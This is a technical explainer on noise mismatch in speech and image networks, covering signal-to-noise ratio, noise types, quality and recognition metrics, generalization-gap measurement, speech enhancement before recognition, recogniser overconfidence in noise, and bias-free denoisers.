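# Noise mismatch in neural networks: how performance falls when noise type and signal-to-noise ratio change, and how adaptation restores it

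## Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and mismatch

Noise mismatch is a difference between the noise in a neural network's training data and the noise in the recordings or images it later processes. The noise may differ in type, in strength, or in both. A network that cleans up speech, for example, usually learns from pairs of recordings of the same sentence, one with noise and one without. If all of those pairs contained traffic noise at moderate volume and the user then sits in a loud restaurant, the output is often worse than it was in the laboratory. Adaptation, which is further training on data from the new conditions, can recover part of the lost performance.

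### The additive model and the signal-to-noise ratio

Most work on speech starts from an additive model. A clean signal x, such as the sampled waveform of a voice, reaches the microphone together with a noise n, and the recording y is their sum:

y = x + n

Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Adaptation of Speech Enhancement Models in Real-World Environments*, use this additive model for small networks that adapt on the listening device. Sound pressures from separate sources add up in the air, so the model is accurate for background sounds. It leaves out room echo and microphone distortion.

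The power P of a signal is the average of its squared samples. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the two powers on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(Pₓ / Pₙ)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the signal and the noise have equal power. Each increase of 10 dB multiplies the power ratio by ten, and an increase of 3 dB roughly doubles it. A negative value means the noise has more power than the signal.

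Researchers seldom wait for a recording at the SNR they want. They take clean speech and a separate noise clip, multiply the noise by a factor g, and add the two. For a desired SNR of S decibels the factor is

g = √( Pₓ / (Pₙ × 10^(S/10)) )

Suppose that the speech has a power of 0.010 and a café recording has a power of 0.004. Mixed without scaling, they have an SNR of 10 log₁₀(2.5), about 4 dB. An SNR of 5 dB requires a noise power of 0.010 / 3.16 = 0.00316. Because power grows with the square of amplitude, the noise amplitude must be multiplied by g = √(0.00316 / 0.004) = 0.89. An SNR of −5 dB requires a noise power of 0.0316, so g = 2.81. The speech is identical in both mixtures, but the noise has ten times as much power at −5 dB as at 5 dB. Cheng and Liu mixed their training data this way, drawing the SNR at random between −5 and 20 dB.

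A clip's SNR is an average over its whole length, so the ratio at a given moment can be far from it, such as during a pause in speech or a sudden clatter in a café. Adding silence to the speech also changes the average. If a clip at 5 dB is extended with silence as long as the speech while the noise continues, the average speech power halves and the SNR drops to 2 dB, although no word has become harder to hear.

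Image researchers usually state the strength of noise as its standard deviation σ, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. In *Masked Image Training for Generalizable Deep Image Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023) trained all their networks on Gaussian noise (random values from a normal distribution) with σ = 15. At a fixed σ, a bright picture has a higher SNR than a dark one. Some imaging texts define SNR as the mean pixel value divided by the standard deviation, which gives different numbers from the power ratio.

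### Kinds of noise

Noise type is the statistical character of the noise apart from its strength. For sound, this is mainly how the power is spread over frequency and how it changes over time. White noise has equal power at all frequencies. A fan makes stationary noise, whose statistics stay roughly constant, so an estimate made during a pause in the speech is still roughly right a second later. A siren makes non-stationary noise, as do the cafés, bars and office buildings in Cheng and Liu's test recordings. Babble, the sound of many people talking at once, is difficult to handle because it occupies the same frequencies as the wanted voice and rises and falls at similar rates.

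Two noises at the same SNR can do very different amounts of damage. Taal, Hendriks and colleagues (2011), in *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech*, drew on a listening test with four noises: a cafeteria, a bottling hall, a car interior, and artificial noise with the average spectrum of speech. Two of the SNRs in the test were those at which the average listener understood 20% and 50% of the words. Using the same SNR for all four noises would not have made them equally hard.

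Image noise also varies in how much it depends on the underlying image. Chen and colleagues tested their denoisers on several kinds of artificial noise, most of which do not fit the simple additive model.

| Noise | How it arises in the test images | Relation to the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | An independent random value added to each pixel | Additive, independent of the image |
| Spatially correlated | Gaussian noise, averaged over 3 × 3 pixels and then added | Additive, independent of the image, but neighbouring errors resemble each other |
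| Speckle | y = x + n·x, with n random and of mean zero | Multiplicative: bright areas receive more noise |
| Poisson | Random counts, as in the arrival of photons, times a scaling factor | Depends on the signal |
| Salt-and-pepper | A small share of pixels turns black or white | Replaces the signal |

The additive model y = x + n is informative only when n is independent of x, because any noisy image y fits it if n is defined as y − x. Only the top two rows meet this condition. With Poisson noise, a pixel that receives N photons on average fluctuates by about √N, so brighter pixels have more noise in absolute terms but less relative to the signal (10% at 100 photons, 1% at 10,000). Salt-and-pepper noise erases the original value of each affected pixel, so a denoiser has to estimate it from the neighbouring pixels. Chen and colleagues also mixed several types of noise. The order of mixing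 matters because speckle multiplies any noise already in the image.

Blur and downsampling add nothing random to an image, so they have no SNR. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and the table of weights is called the kernel. Downsampling does the same and then discards most of the pixels. For both, a mismatch means a different kernel. Benchmarks that include these degradations need another measure of strength. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers on a benchmark with 15 types of corruption, including noise, at five levels of severity each. Type and severity vary separately across the 75 target conditions, but severity 3 of one type has no fixed relation to severity 3 of another.

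### The tasks and their scores

Speech enhancement computes an estimate x̂ of the clean speech from the noisy recording. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, and noise causes wrong words in that text. Image restoration estimates a clean image from a degraded one. It includes denoising, deblurring and super-resolution (recovering a large image from a small one).

PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) compares processed speech with the clean original to predict the quality rating that listeners would give. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) defined it in *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), a standard for narrow-band telephone calls and speech codecs. The ITU deleted the standard as out of date on 5 January 2024 and points users to a successor, P.863. Researchers, including Cheng and Liu, still report PESQ, presumably because so many older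 results use it.

Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) estimates how well a listener would understand the words, not how pleasant they sound. Taal and colleagues split the clean and the degraded speech into 15 frequency bands and overlapping 384-millisecond segments. They correlate the changes in loudness between the two versions in each band and segment, then average the correlations. The short segments keep a few loud passages from dominating the score.

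SI-SDR, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, measures how closely the output waveform matches the clean one, in decibels. Plain SNR could do this, with the error x − x̂ in place of the noise, but it has a loophole that Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, worked out. Take speech and noise of equal power, uncorrelated with each other, so that the mixture stands at 0 dB. Halve the volume of the mixture, and call the result an estimate of the speech. The SNR rises by 3 dB although no noise has gone. SI-SDR closes the loophole by rescaling the clean reference to fit the estimate:

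SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀( ‖αx‖² / ‖αx − x̂‖² ), with α = x̂ᵀx / ‖x‖²

A short burst of distortion can lower the score for a whole clip even when it barely affects understanding, as *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation* (2024) points out.

In Cheng and Liu's figures for unprocessed noisy speech, the three scores respond differently to the same change in SNR. STOI is in percent.

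| SNR of the mixture | PESQ | STOI | SI-SDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 to 0 dB | 1.08 | 67.88 | −3.89 dB |
| 0 to 5 dB | 1.16 | 81.48 | 2.53 dB |
| 5 to 10 dB | 1.35 | 89.25 | 7.49 dB |

SI-SDR is close to the middle of each SNR range, as expected, because α is near 1 for an unprocessed mixture and the formula then reduces to the ordinary SNR. From the noisiest range to the next, STOI rises by almost 14 points, while PESQ, which is near the bottom of its scale, rises by 0.08. A small PESQ improvement in heavy noise may therefore accompany a much larger change in how much people can understand.

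All three scores need the clean speech, which isn't available for a real recording made in a restaurant. DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings from the processed audio alone. Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2021), in *DNSMOS P.835*, used about 30,000 rated clips to train a version that gives separate scores for the speech, the background and the overall impression. They tested it on 17 noise suppressors and 850 new clips. The overall score had a correlation of 0.98 with human ratings when averaged over all of a suppressor's clips, and 0.82 for individual clips. Part of the scatter comes from the human ratings, because the correlation between two panels that rate the same clips is only about 0.7 or 0.8. DNSMOS is good evidence of which of two systems is better overall, but weaker evidence about a single recording.

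The standard score for images is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how close the output's pixels are to the clean ones. It equals 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error). An untreated image with Gaussian noise of σ = 15 scores about 24.6 dB, so a denoiser has to score higher than that. PSNR is a questionable guide to how good an image looks, so Chen and colleagues also report two other similarity measures.

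Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken, so it needs a correct transcript but no clean audio. *Stride-k Subsampling* (Cho, Choi and Kim, 2026) reports that the largest model of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has a WER of 4.31% on clean read speech and 11.66% on recordings that volunteers made in varied conditions. The two collections also differ in speakers and microphones, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to noise.

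### Source domain, target domain and three cases of mismatch

The source domain is the set of conditions in the training data, and the target domain is the set of conditions in which the network is used. Mathematically, each is a probability distribution over signals. Cheng and Liu's source domain is wide, with 760 hours of clean speech from over 6,000 speakers and more than 65,000 noise clips. Their target domains are single scenes, each with one noise location, two to five speakers and a narrow range of SNR. They built 111 target domains from 37 noise scenarios at three ranges of SNR.

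In the simplest case, only the signal-to-noise ratio changes, as when a network trained on white noise at 10 dB must handle white noise at −5 dB. Cheng and Liu's noisiest scenes go down to −8 dB, 3 dB below anything in their training data, but the background noise in those scenes also comes from a different collection.

The noise type can also change while the level stays the same. The spatially correlated noise used by Chen and colleagues comes close to this case. They start from Gaussian noise with σ between 40 and 55, far above the 15 of the training images, but averaging over nine independent pixels divides the standard deviation by three, to between 13 and 18. The noise the networks receive is therefore about as strong as in training but differs in texture.

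Most real changes alter both the noise type and the signal-to-noise ratio, and often the voices and the microphone too. An experiment that changes everything at once is realistic, but it can't show which change caused a loss in performance. The line between old and new noise types is also less sharp than the terms suggest, because noise from another café is only partly new if the network was trained on 65,000 noise clips.

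### What data is available for adaptation

The choice of remedy depends less on the mismatch than on the available data. The most useful target data are pairs of noisy inputs and clean references, which are scarce because a microphone in a restaurant, for example, records voice and noise already mixed. Chen and colleagues imitated this scarcity by using only two pairs of smartphone photographs. Where the additive model holds, an engineer can create substitute pairs by scaling a recording of the noise alone and adding it to clean speech from elsewhere, as in the worked example above. This does not work for speckle or Poisson noise, which depends on the underlying image.

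More often, only noisy inputs are available, ranging from hours of data to a single input that must be processed immediately. It then matters a great deal whether the original training data are still available. According to Wang and colleagues, the supplier of a network may withhold the data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and a device in use may lack the computing power to process them again.

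| Target data | Source data during adaptation | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy inputs with clean references | Not needed | Fine-tuning |
| Noisy inputs, collected in advance | Yes | Unsupervised domain adaptation |
| Noisy inputs, collected in advance | No | Source-free domain adaptation |
| The input or batch now in hand | Usually no | Test-time adaptation |

The boundaries between the categories are gradual. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) places "source-light" methods between the extremes, since they use unlabelled source data, for instance to record summary statistics for comparison with the target data. The settings also differ in when target data becomes available. One-shot domain adaptation has one target example during training, whereas test-time adaptation, as defined in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), has none.

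Adapting without the source data can increase errors. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers. Joint training on both domains lowered the error to 38.7%. Their own method, which uses only target data, raised it from 71.3% to 79.8%, although it reduced errors on most of their other tests. The change from handwritten digits to house numbers is harder than added noise, so the size of the effect may not carry over to noise.

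Adaptation methods also differ in what they do when conditions change again. Some reset the network to its original weights before each new target. In continual adaptation, the network instead continues from the latest weights, as when Cheng and Liu ran their networks through all 111 scenes in random order. This avoids starting over in each scene, but errors can build up, and the network may get worse at conditions it used to handle well, which is called forgetting.

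## Measuring how much performance is lost

A speech enhancer may score lower in a new place because the noise there is harder for any network to remove, or because the network never trained on similar noise. Often both are true. Adaptation can make up only for the missing training, so the old and new scores alone don't show how much performance it can recover.

### A reference model for difficulty

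Gonzalez, Alstrøm and May (2023), in *Assessing the Generalization Gap of Learning-Based Speech Enhancement Systems*, separate the two causes by training a second network. It has the same architecture as the first, but its training data come from the test condition. Both networks then process the same test recordings. The second network's score serves as a reference for the difficulty of the condition, since it is roughly the best that this architecture can do there. The generalization gap is the first network's shortfall relative to that reference. Averaged over F pairings of training and test conditions, called folds, it is

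G = (100 / F) × Σᵢ (Eᵢ − E_ref,ᵢ) / E_ref,ᵢ

Eᵢ is the first network's improvement over the unprocessed recordings in fold i, measured for instance in decibels of SNR, and E_ref,ᵢ is the reference network's improvement. G is normally a negative percentage. When G is zero, the first network does as well as if it had been trained on the test condition.

Suppose a network improves the SNR by 9 dB in noise like its training noise and by 5 dB in new noise, where a reference network improves it by 6 dB. Of the 4 dB drop, 3 dB occur because the new noise is harder and 1 dB because the network wasn't trained on it. The gap is (5 − 6) / 6, or −17%. In another fold, the network improves the SNR by 6 dB in both the old and the new noise, while the reference reaches 8 dB in the new noise. The score doesn't drop, but only because the new noise is easier. The network still falls 2 dB short of the reference,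 a gap of −25%. The average gap over the two folds is −21%.

Because the gap is a ratio, a small shortfall can produce a large gap when the reference network improves the recordings only slightly. If the reference network raises an intelligibility score by 0.02, a shortfall of 0.01 is a gap of −50%. A network that makes the recordings worse has a gap below −100%.

### New noise, new voices and new rooms

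Gonzalez and colleagues built their conditions from five collections of speech, five of noise and five of room acoustics. They trained each network on either one or four collections of each kind. In the mismatched tests, they took the speech, the noise, the room acoustics or some combination of these from collections left out of training. Every training set contained 30 hours of mixtures, so the networks trained on four collections of each kind had more varied data but the same amount. Even in matched tests, no sentence or stretch of noise occurred in both training and test.

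The simplest of the four architectures is a feedforward network with 1.5 million weights, which computes a volume adjustment for each of 64 frequency bands. Conv-TasNet (4.9 million weights) applies convolutions directly to the waveform. DCCRN (3.7 million) includes a recurrent layer that carries information forward in time, and MANNER (21 million) uses attention to relate distant parts of a recording. The method takes a lot of computation because each architecture needed 40 trained networks, including the references.

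Difficulty varied widely between collections. Under matched conditions, Conv-TasNet improved the SNR by 11.25 dB on one set of collections and by 6.58 dB on another. A researcher who trained on the first set and tested on the second could easily mistake this difference in difficulty for poor generalization.

New noise was easier to handle than new voices, provided that the training noise was varied. With four noise collections in training, the gap in SNR improvement was no worse than −5% for Conv-TasNet, DCCRN and MANNER. When tested on new voices, Conv-TasNet trained on a single speech corpus had a gap of −68% on ESTOI, an extended version of the STOI intelligibility score. Even with four corpora, its gap on PESQ was −35%. New rooms reduced performance less than new noise or new voices for networks trained on one collection, and about as much as new noise for those trained on four.

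The table gives the average SNR improvement in matched tests and in tests where voices, noise and room were all new.

| Network | One collection of each kind: matched | All new | Gap | Four collections of each kind: matched | All new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 6.30 dB | 3.78 dB | −31% | 5.47 dB | 5.19 dB | −17% |
| Conv-TasNet | 9.24 dB | 3.09 dB | −64% | 8.50 dB | 6.24 dB | −32% |
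| DCCRN | 7.84 dB | 3.50 dB | −52% | 7.24 dB | 6.09 dB | −22% |
| MANNER | 7.60 dB | 3.29 dB | −54% | 7.06 dB | 6.18 dB | −19% |

With one collection of each kind, Conv-TasNet was the best network in matched tests and the worst when everything was new. The same happened on ESTOI, where its improvement fell from 0.22 to 0.01. On PESQ it also fell from first place, but DCCRN finished slightly lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the feedforward network held up better because it is small and uses coarse, hand-designed features, so it is less able to specialise to its training data.

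The gap alone is a poor guide to choosing a network. With four collections of each kind, Conv-TasNet still had the largest gap but also the highest SNR improvement in the fully new conditions, while the feedforward network had the smallest gap and the lowest improvement. The feedforward network's raw scores would also be misleading without the reference. They averaged 5.00 dB when one factor was new and 5.19 dB when all three were, so the network seemed to do slightly better under more mismatch. But its gap widened from −8% to −17%, because the reference networks' scores rose much more on the same recordings.

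The method has a weakness when there are only five noise collections. If the network under test trains on four of them, its reference trains only on the fifth and specializes in it. A network specialized in one collection will usually outperform a more general network on that collection, so the gap between the two can't close completely. The −5% for new noise therefore probably overstates the loss caused by unfamiliarity.

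Gonzalez and colleagues drew the SNR from the same range, −5 to 10 dB, in all training and test data, so their results cover changes in the type of noise but not in its level. The same method could easily measure the effect of level by training one network at 5 to 10 dB and a reference network at −5 to 0 dB, then testing both at −5 to 0 dB. The method would work equally well for image denoisers on new kinds of noise.

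### Word error rate against SNR

A reference model for a large speech recogniser would mean repeating a training run on tens or hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, so researchers usually add noise to clean recordings instead and plot the WER against the SNR. Cho and colleagues did this with two sizes of Whisper, adding white noise to 200 utterances of read speech. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), the developers' report on two newer Nvidia recognisers, gives a similar series of measurements with recorded music and noise.

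| Recogniser | Added noise | Clean | 20 or 25 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Small | White | 4.72% | 4.84% | 7.87% | 12.65% | 27.73% | – |
| Whisper Large-v3 | White | 4.21% | 4.38% | 5.04% | 7.32% | 15.34% | – |
| Canary-1B-v2 | Music and noise | 2.18% | 2.01% | 2.29% | 2.80% | 5.08% | 19.38% |
| Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 | Music and noise | 1.92% | 1.96% | 2.15% | 2.62% | 4.82% | 12.21% |

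All four models hold steady at first and then deteriorate quickly as the noise increases. The two Whisper models are half a point apart on clean speech and 12 points apart at 0 dB. Canary makes slightly fewer errors at 25 dB than with almost no noise, which its developers attribute to the noisy recordings in its training data. The Nvidia models have lower error rates than Whisper, but they were tested on different speech recordings and different noise, so this doesn't prove that they cope better.

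Current recognisers differ little on clean speech. In *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark of speech in simulated rooms, every system had a WER between 3.8% and 5.4% when the speaker was close to the microphone. With a distant speaker, the mean rose to 10.1% at high SNR, 20.5% at medium SNR and 41.3% at low SNR, where the systems were about 30 points apart. Both echo and noise contribute to these figures. The smallest Whisper model reached 137%. A WER above 100% is possible because inserted words count as errors, and Whisper sometimes produces fluent text that nobody spoke.

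Noise can also reverse the ranking of systems. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compares language models that take in audio directly with cascades, in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a text model then answers. One task was to judge whether a spoken sentence was positive or negative. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an older model, beat a Whisper cascade by 2.0 percentage points on clean audio but was 5.6 points behind it in babble at 0 dB. The voices were synthetic, and only the answers were scored, so a transcription error mattered only if it changed the judgement.

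A much larger reversal appears in the transcription results of *RSA-Bench* (2026), which adds up to four noise sources to a recording. In one of its scenes, Qwen3-Omni was more accurate than StepAudio2 without added noise (a WER of 1.72% against 3.90%) and with one noise source. It was much less accurate with two sources (48.41% against 20.47%) and with four (557.20% against 66.67%). A WER of 557% requires at least four and a half extra words for every word spoken, so the output was no longer a usable transcript.

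None of these curves separates the errors caused by mismatch from those that occur because noisy speech is harder to recognise. At 0 dB the noise covers some of the quieter speech sounds, so even a recogniser trained at 0 dB would make more errors there than on clean speech. But some of the rise in errors is avoidable, since *ASR Under Noise* (2025) found that training Whisper on noisy speech reduced it for Javanese and Sundanese.

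Comparing recognisers shows roughly how much of the loss comes from the difficulty of the noisy speech itself. de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, tested 20 people and several recognisers on noisy English speech at −2.5 to 10 dB. The word accuracy (100% minus the WER) of QuartzNet, an older recogniser, fell from 94.6% on clean speech to 58.2% on noisy speech, while Parakeet's fell only from 97.0% to 95.0%. Nearly all the words were therefore recoverable from the noisy audio, so difficulty can't explain most of QuartzNet's loss. The difference between the two recognisers isn't a proper generalization gap, because Parakeet is also about thirty times larger and was trained on far more data of every kind.

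### Enhancement before recognition

Running noisy recordings through a speech enhancer before recognition has had mixed results. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that conventional recognisers combined with an enhancement front end achieved top results in recent recognition challenges. But most direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are much less favourable to enhancement, at least for recognisers already trained on noisy speech.

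De Oliveira and colleagues passed their noisy recordings through five enhancers. The last column gives the range of word accuracy across them.

| Listener | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, then enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 69.0–81.2% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 59.7–72.7% |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 68.5–81.1% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 73.4–89.8% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 77.9–91.4% |

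All five enhancers helped QuartzNet and four helped wav2vec2, but all five made recognition worse for Parakeet, Whisper and the human listeners. De Oliveira and colleagues think this is probably because the large recognisers were trained on plenty of noisy speech but little or no speech distorted by enhancers. The enhancer then removes a mismatch that had little effect on accuracy and introduces one that reduces it. This explanation fits less well for people, who may lose speech cues that the enhancer removed along with the noise.

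All five enhancers in this test were also outside their source domain, since they had trained on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard collection of noisy speech, and the test recordings came from elsewhere. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, show how much this can matter. They trained the enhancer MP-SENet on VoiceBank-DEMAND, then used it on that collection's test set and on real recordings from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and street junctions. The figures are WERs.

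| Recogniser | VoiceBank-DEMAND: noisy | Enhanced | Blended | Real recordings: noisy | Enhanced | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 3.12% | 2.34% | 2.24% | 6.48% | 15.75% | 5.86% |
| Parakeet | 2.18% | 1.52% | 1.35% | 6.22% | 14.72% | 5.55% |
| wav2vec2 | 11.39% | 8.09% | 7.61% | 42.24% | 30.91% | 24.03% |

The enhancer helped all three recognisers on familiar material. On the real recordings, it more than doubled the errors of Whisper and Parakeet but still helped wav2vec2, which made so many errors without it that the enhancer's distortions did less harm than the noise.

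The "blended" columns come from a simple repair that needs no training. Li and colleagues add the noisy recording y and the enhanced version x̂ in proportions that depend on the recogniser's confidence c in each:

x̄ = S·y + (1 − S)·x̂, with S = c(y) / (c(y) + c(x̂))

Blending the noisy recording with its enhanced version restores speech cues that the enhancer removed, while still lowering the noise. With MP-SENet, the blend did better than both the noisy and the enhanced audio in every column of the table. With Demucs, a weaker enhancer, Whisper's WER on the real recordings rose from 6.48% to 29.65% after enhancement and fell to 6.60% after blending, which is still slightly worse than with the original audio.

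An enhancer may not help recognition even on the collection it was trained on. In *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested six enhancers on VoiceBank-DEMAND, extended with mixtures at 0 to −7.5 dB. All six improved SI-SDR, PESQ and STOI, but only one lowered Whisper's WER, from 6.54% to 6.05%. The worst raised it to 12.09%. MetricGAN+, which had trained on the collection, improved PESQ from 1.61 to 2.77 but raised the WER to 10.59%.

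Huo and colleagues then varied the strength of the enhancement. Many enhancers multiply each small patch of time and frequency by a gain A, which is low where the network detects mostly noise. Replacing A with A^α, for α between 0 and 1, weakens the enhancement. At α = 0.25, a 20 dB cut becomes a 5 dB cut. With one of the enhancers, wav2vec 2.0 did best near full strength (α = 0.85), where its WER fell from 17.13% to 10.20%. Whisper did best at α = 0.25, where its WER fell from 6.44% to 5.57%, but at full strength its WER was 6.46%. They chose the best α on the test recordings themselves, so these gains are somewhat overstated. In a second test with simulated echo, no strength helped Whisper noticeably.

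The most uniformly negative result comes from *When De-noising Hurts*, a technical report by the health software company EkaCare. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) recorded 500 mock medical consultations, added three kinds of noise at three strengths each, and transcribed the original and noisy versions with four recognisers, with and without MetricGAN+. Enhancement increased the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, including those without added noise, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. In hospital background noise at 10 dB, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.82% to 25.83%. The report tested only MetricGAN+, which is also among the worst for recognition in the comparison of six, so the result is stronger evidence against MetricGAN+ than against enhancement in general.

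Speech quality scores can improve while recognition gets worse. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (2026), MetricGAN+ raised PESQ from 1.76 to 1.94 on a collection of spoken commands, while Whisper's WER rose from 53.1% to 64.7%. Whisper's WER was already 50.7% on the clean versions, so the noise had added only 2.4 points, and even a perfect enhancer could have removed no more than that. Testing on clean speech first would have shown how little a front end could help.

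### Overconfidence in noise

When a recogniser is in use, there is no correct transcript from which to calculate WER. However, the recogniser still gives a confidence, the probability that it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of its output. If confidence fell by as much as accuracy, it would measure the loss without a transcript. In a well-calibrated recogniser, confidence matches accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the tokens with a confidence of 80% are correct.

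Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, checked this for a medium-sized English version of Whisper. They mixed 400 test sentences with artificial noise that has the spectrum and rhythm of speech but no words, at signal-to-noise ratios from 10 down to −18 dB in 1 dB steps. They counted a token as overconfident if it was wrong and had a confidence of at least 0.7. They also computed the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bins, weighted by the number of tokens in each.

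| SNR | Overconfident tokens | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 5.0% | 0.041 |
| 0 to 5 dB | 5.0% | 0.036 |
| −5 to 0 dB | 5.1% | 0.038 |
| −10 to −5 dB | 8.1% | 0.057 |
| −15 to −10 dB | 12.7% | 0.112 |
| −18 to −15 dB | 22.4% | 0.240 |

Whisper's WER starts to climb steeply below 0 dB, but its confidence remains about as well calibrated as before until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB. In heavier noise the confidence becomes misleading, and in the worst band more than a fifth of all tokens are wrong with high confidence. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers first removed obviously invented outputs.

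They also trained a small add-on network that identifies suspicious tokens and lowers their confidence without changing the words. Between −18 and −5 dB, it cut the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of overconfident tokens from 11.1% to 6.6%. Between −5 and 0 dB, where Whisper needed little correction, it doubled the calibration error from 0.038 to 0.076. They had trained it on noise of the same artificial kind and only at the lowest SNRs, so it is also subject to mismatch.

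Confidence can also mislead in milder conditions when used to choose between two versions of the same recording. Li and colleagues compared Parakeet's confidence scores for noisy and enhanced versions of 2,640 utterances from buses, cafés and streets, half of them real and half simulated. The two versions had different error rates in 1,099 cases, and in 240 of those (22%), the version with more errors had the higher confidence score. On the real recordings, always choosing the version with the higher score gave a WER of 6.07%, only slightly better than the 6.22% for untreated audio. Blending the two versions gave 5.55%.

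## Why networks fail at unfamiliar noise levels

A denoiser has to remove more from a very noisy input than from a slightly noisy one. If it learned how much to remove at one noise level, it will remove too much or too little at another. Even a denoiser with one adjustable number has this problem, and simple algebra gives the exact size of the loss.

### A denoiser with one gain

Let the clean signal x have mean zero and variance s², and let the noise n be independent of it, with mean zero and variance v. The signal-to-noise ratio is then s²/v. The denoiser multiplies the noisy value y = x + n by a fixed gain g, which gives a mean squared error of

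E(g) = (1 − g)² s² + g² v

Here (1 − g)² s² is the signal that the denoiser removes by mistake, and g² v is the noise that it lets through. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best gain:

g* = s² / (s² + v)

Completing the square gives the error of any other gain:

E(g) = s²v / (s² + v) + (g − g*)² (s² + v)

No gain can reduce the error below s²v / (s² + v), so this term measures how difficult the noise level is. The excess error, (g − g*)² (s² + v), arises only when the gain was set for another level. It corresponds to the shortfall that Gonzalez and colleagues measured against a reference network.

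With s² = 1, training at v = 0.25 (an SNR of 6 dB) gives a gain of 0.8, and training at v = 1 (0 dB) gives a gain of 0.5. The table shows how each denoiser performs at the noise level the other was trained on.

| Trained at | Tested at | Gain used | Best gain | Signal lost | Noise left | Total error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.25 | v = 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
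| v = 1 | v = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.20 |

When the noise is stronger than in training, the denoiser removes too little of it, and almost all of the error is leftover noise. The error rises from 0.20 at the training level to 0.68. Of this 0.48 increase, 0.30 arises because stronger noise is harder to remove, and 0.18 is due to the mismatch between the training and test noise levels.

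When the noise is weaker than in training, most of the error comes from lost signal. The total error is 0.3125, higher than the untreated input's 0.25, so switching the denoiser off would give a better result. The excess over the minimum possible error is smaller than when the noise is stronger than in training (0.11 against 0.18), but larger as a proportion of that minimum (56% against 36%).

### Net bias in deep networks

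A deep network could in principle avoid this loss by estimating the noise level from the thousands of pixels in a noisy image. In *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) investigated why image denoisers still fail at noise levels outside their training range.

Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants, called biases. The result then usually passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. For a given input, each ReLU either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. Once this on-off pattern is fixed, only multiplications and additions remain, so the whole network reduces to one matrix and one vector:

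f(y) = A_y y + b_y

The matrix and vector have subscripts because both can change when a different input switches on different units. The vector b_y is the net bias, the combined effect of all the constants.

Mohan and colleagues measured the net bias of DnCNN, a standard denoising network with 20 convolutional layers, on 100 small patches of photographs. When the network was trained on noise with σ from 0 to 100, its net bias was small at every noise level. When it was trained on 0 to 55 or 0 to 30, its net bias was small within the training range but grew steeply above it. Performance collapsed at the same point, and the network removed far less noise than was present.

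Soft thresholding, an older denoising method, shows how constants can cause this. It moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount t and sets values smaller than t to zero. Two ReLUs are enough to build it:

f(y) = ReLU(y − t) − ReLU(−y − t)

Suppose the threshold t is 30, three times a training noise of σ = 10. In a flat area that contains only noise, 0.3% of the values exceed the threshold, and the rest become zero. At σ = 90, 74% of the values exceed it, and each of them shrinks by only 30. The net bias is ±30 for every value above the threshold and zero for the others, so its overall size grows as more values exceed the threshold, although t has not changed. The threshold would have to be 270 to work as well as before. A deep network is far more complicated, but its biases also make it depend on the absolute scale of its input.

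Mohan and colleagues therefore removed every additive constant, including those in batch normalization, a step that rescales the values between layers. The resulting bias-free network has a simple scaling property. Multiplying a number by a constant c > 0 does not change its sign, so ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). In the first layer this gives

ReLU(W₁cy) = c ReLU(W₁y)

The next layer then receives an input exactly c times as large, and the same step applies again. Carried through to the last layer, it gives

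f(cy) = c f(y)

The proof fails if the first layer has a bias b₁, because ReLU(cW₁y + b₁) generally differs from c ReLU(W₁y + b₁). Skip connections, which add or append an earlier layer's output, do not affect the proof.

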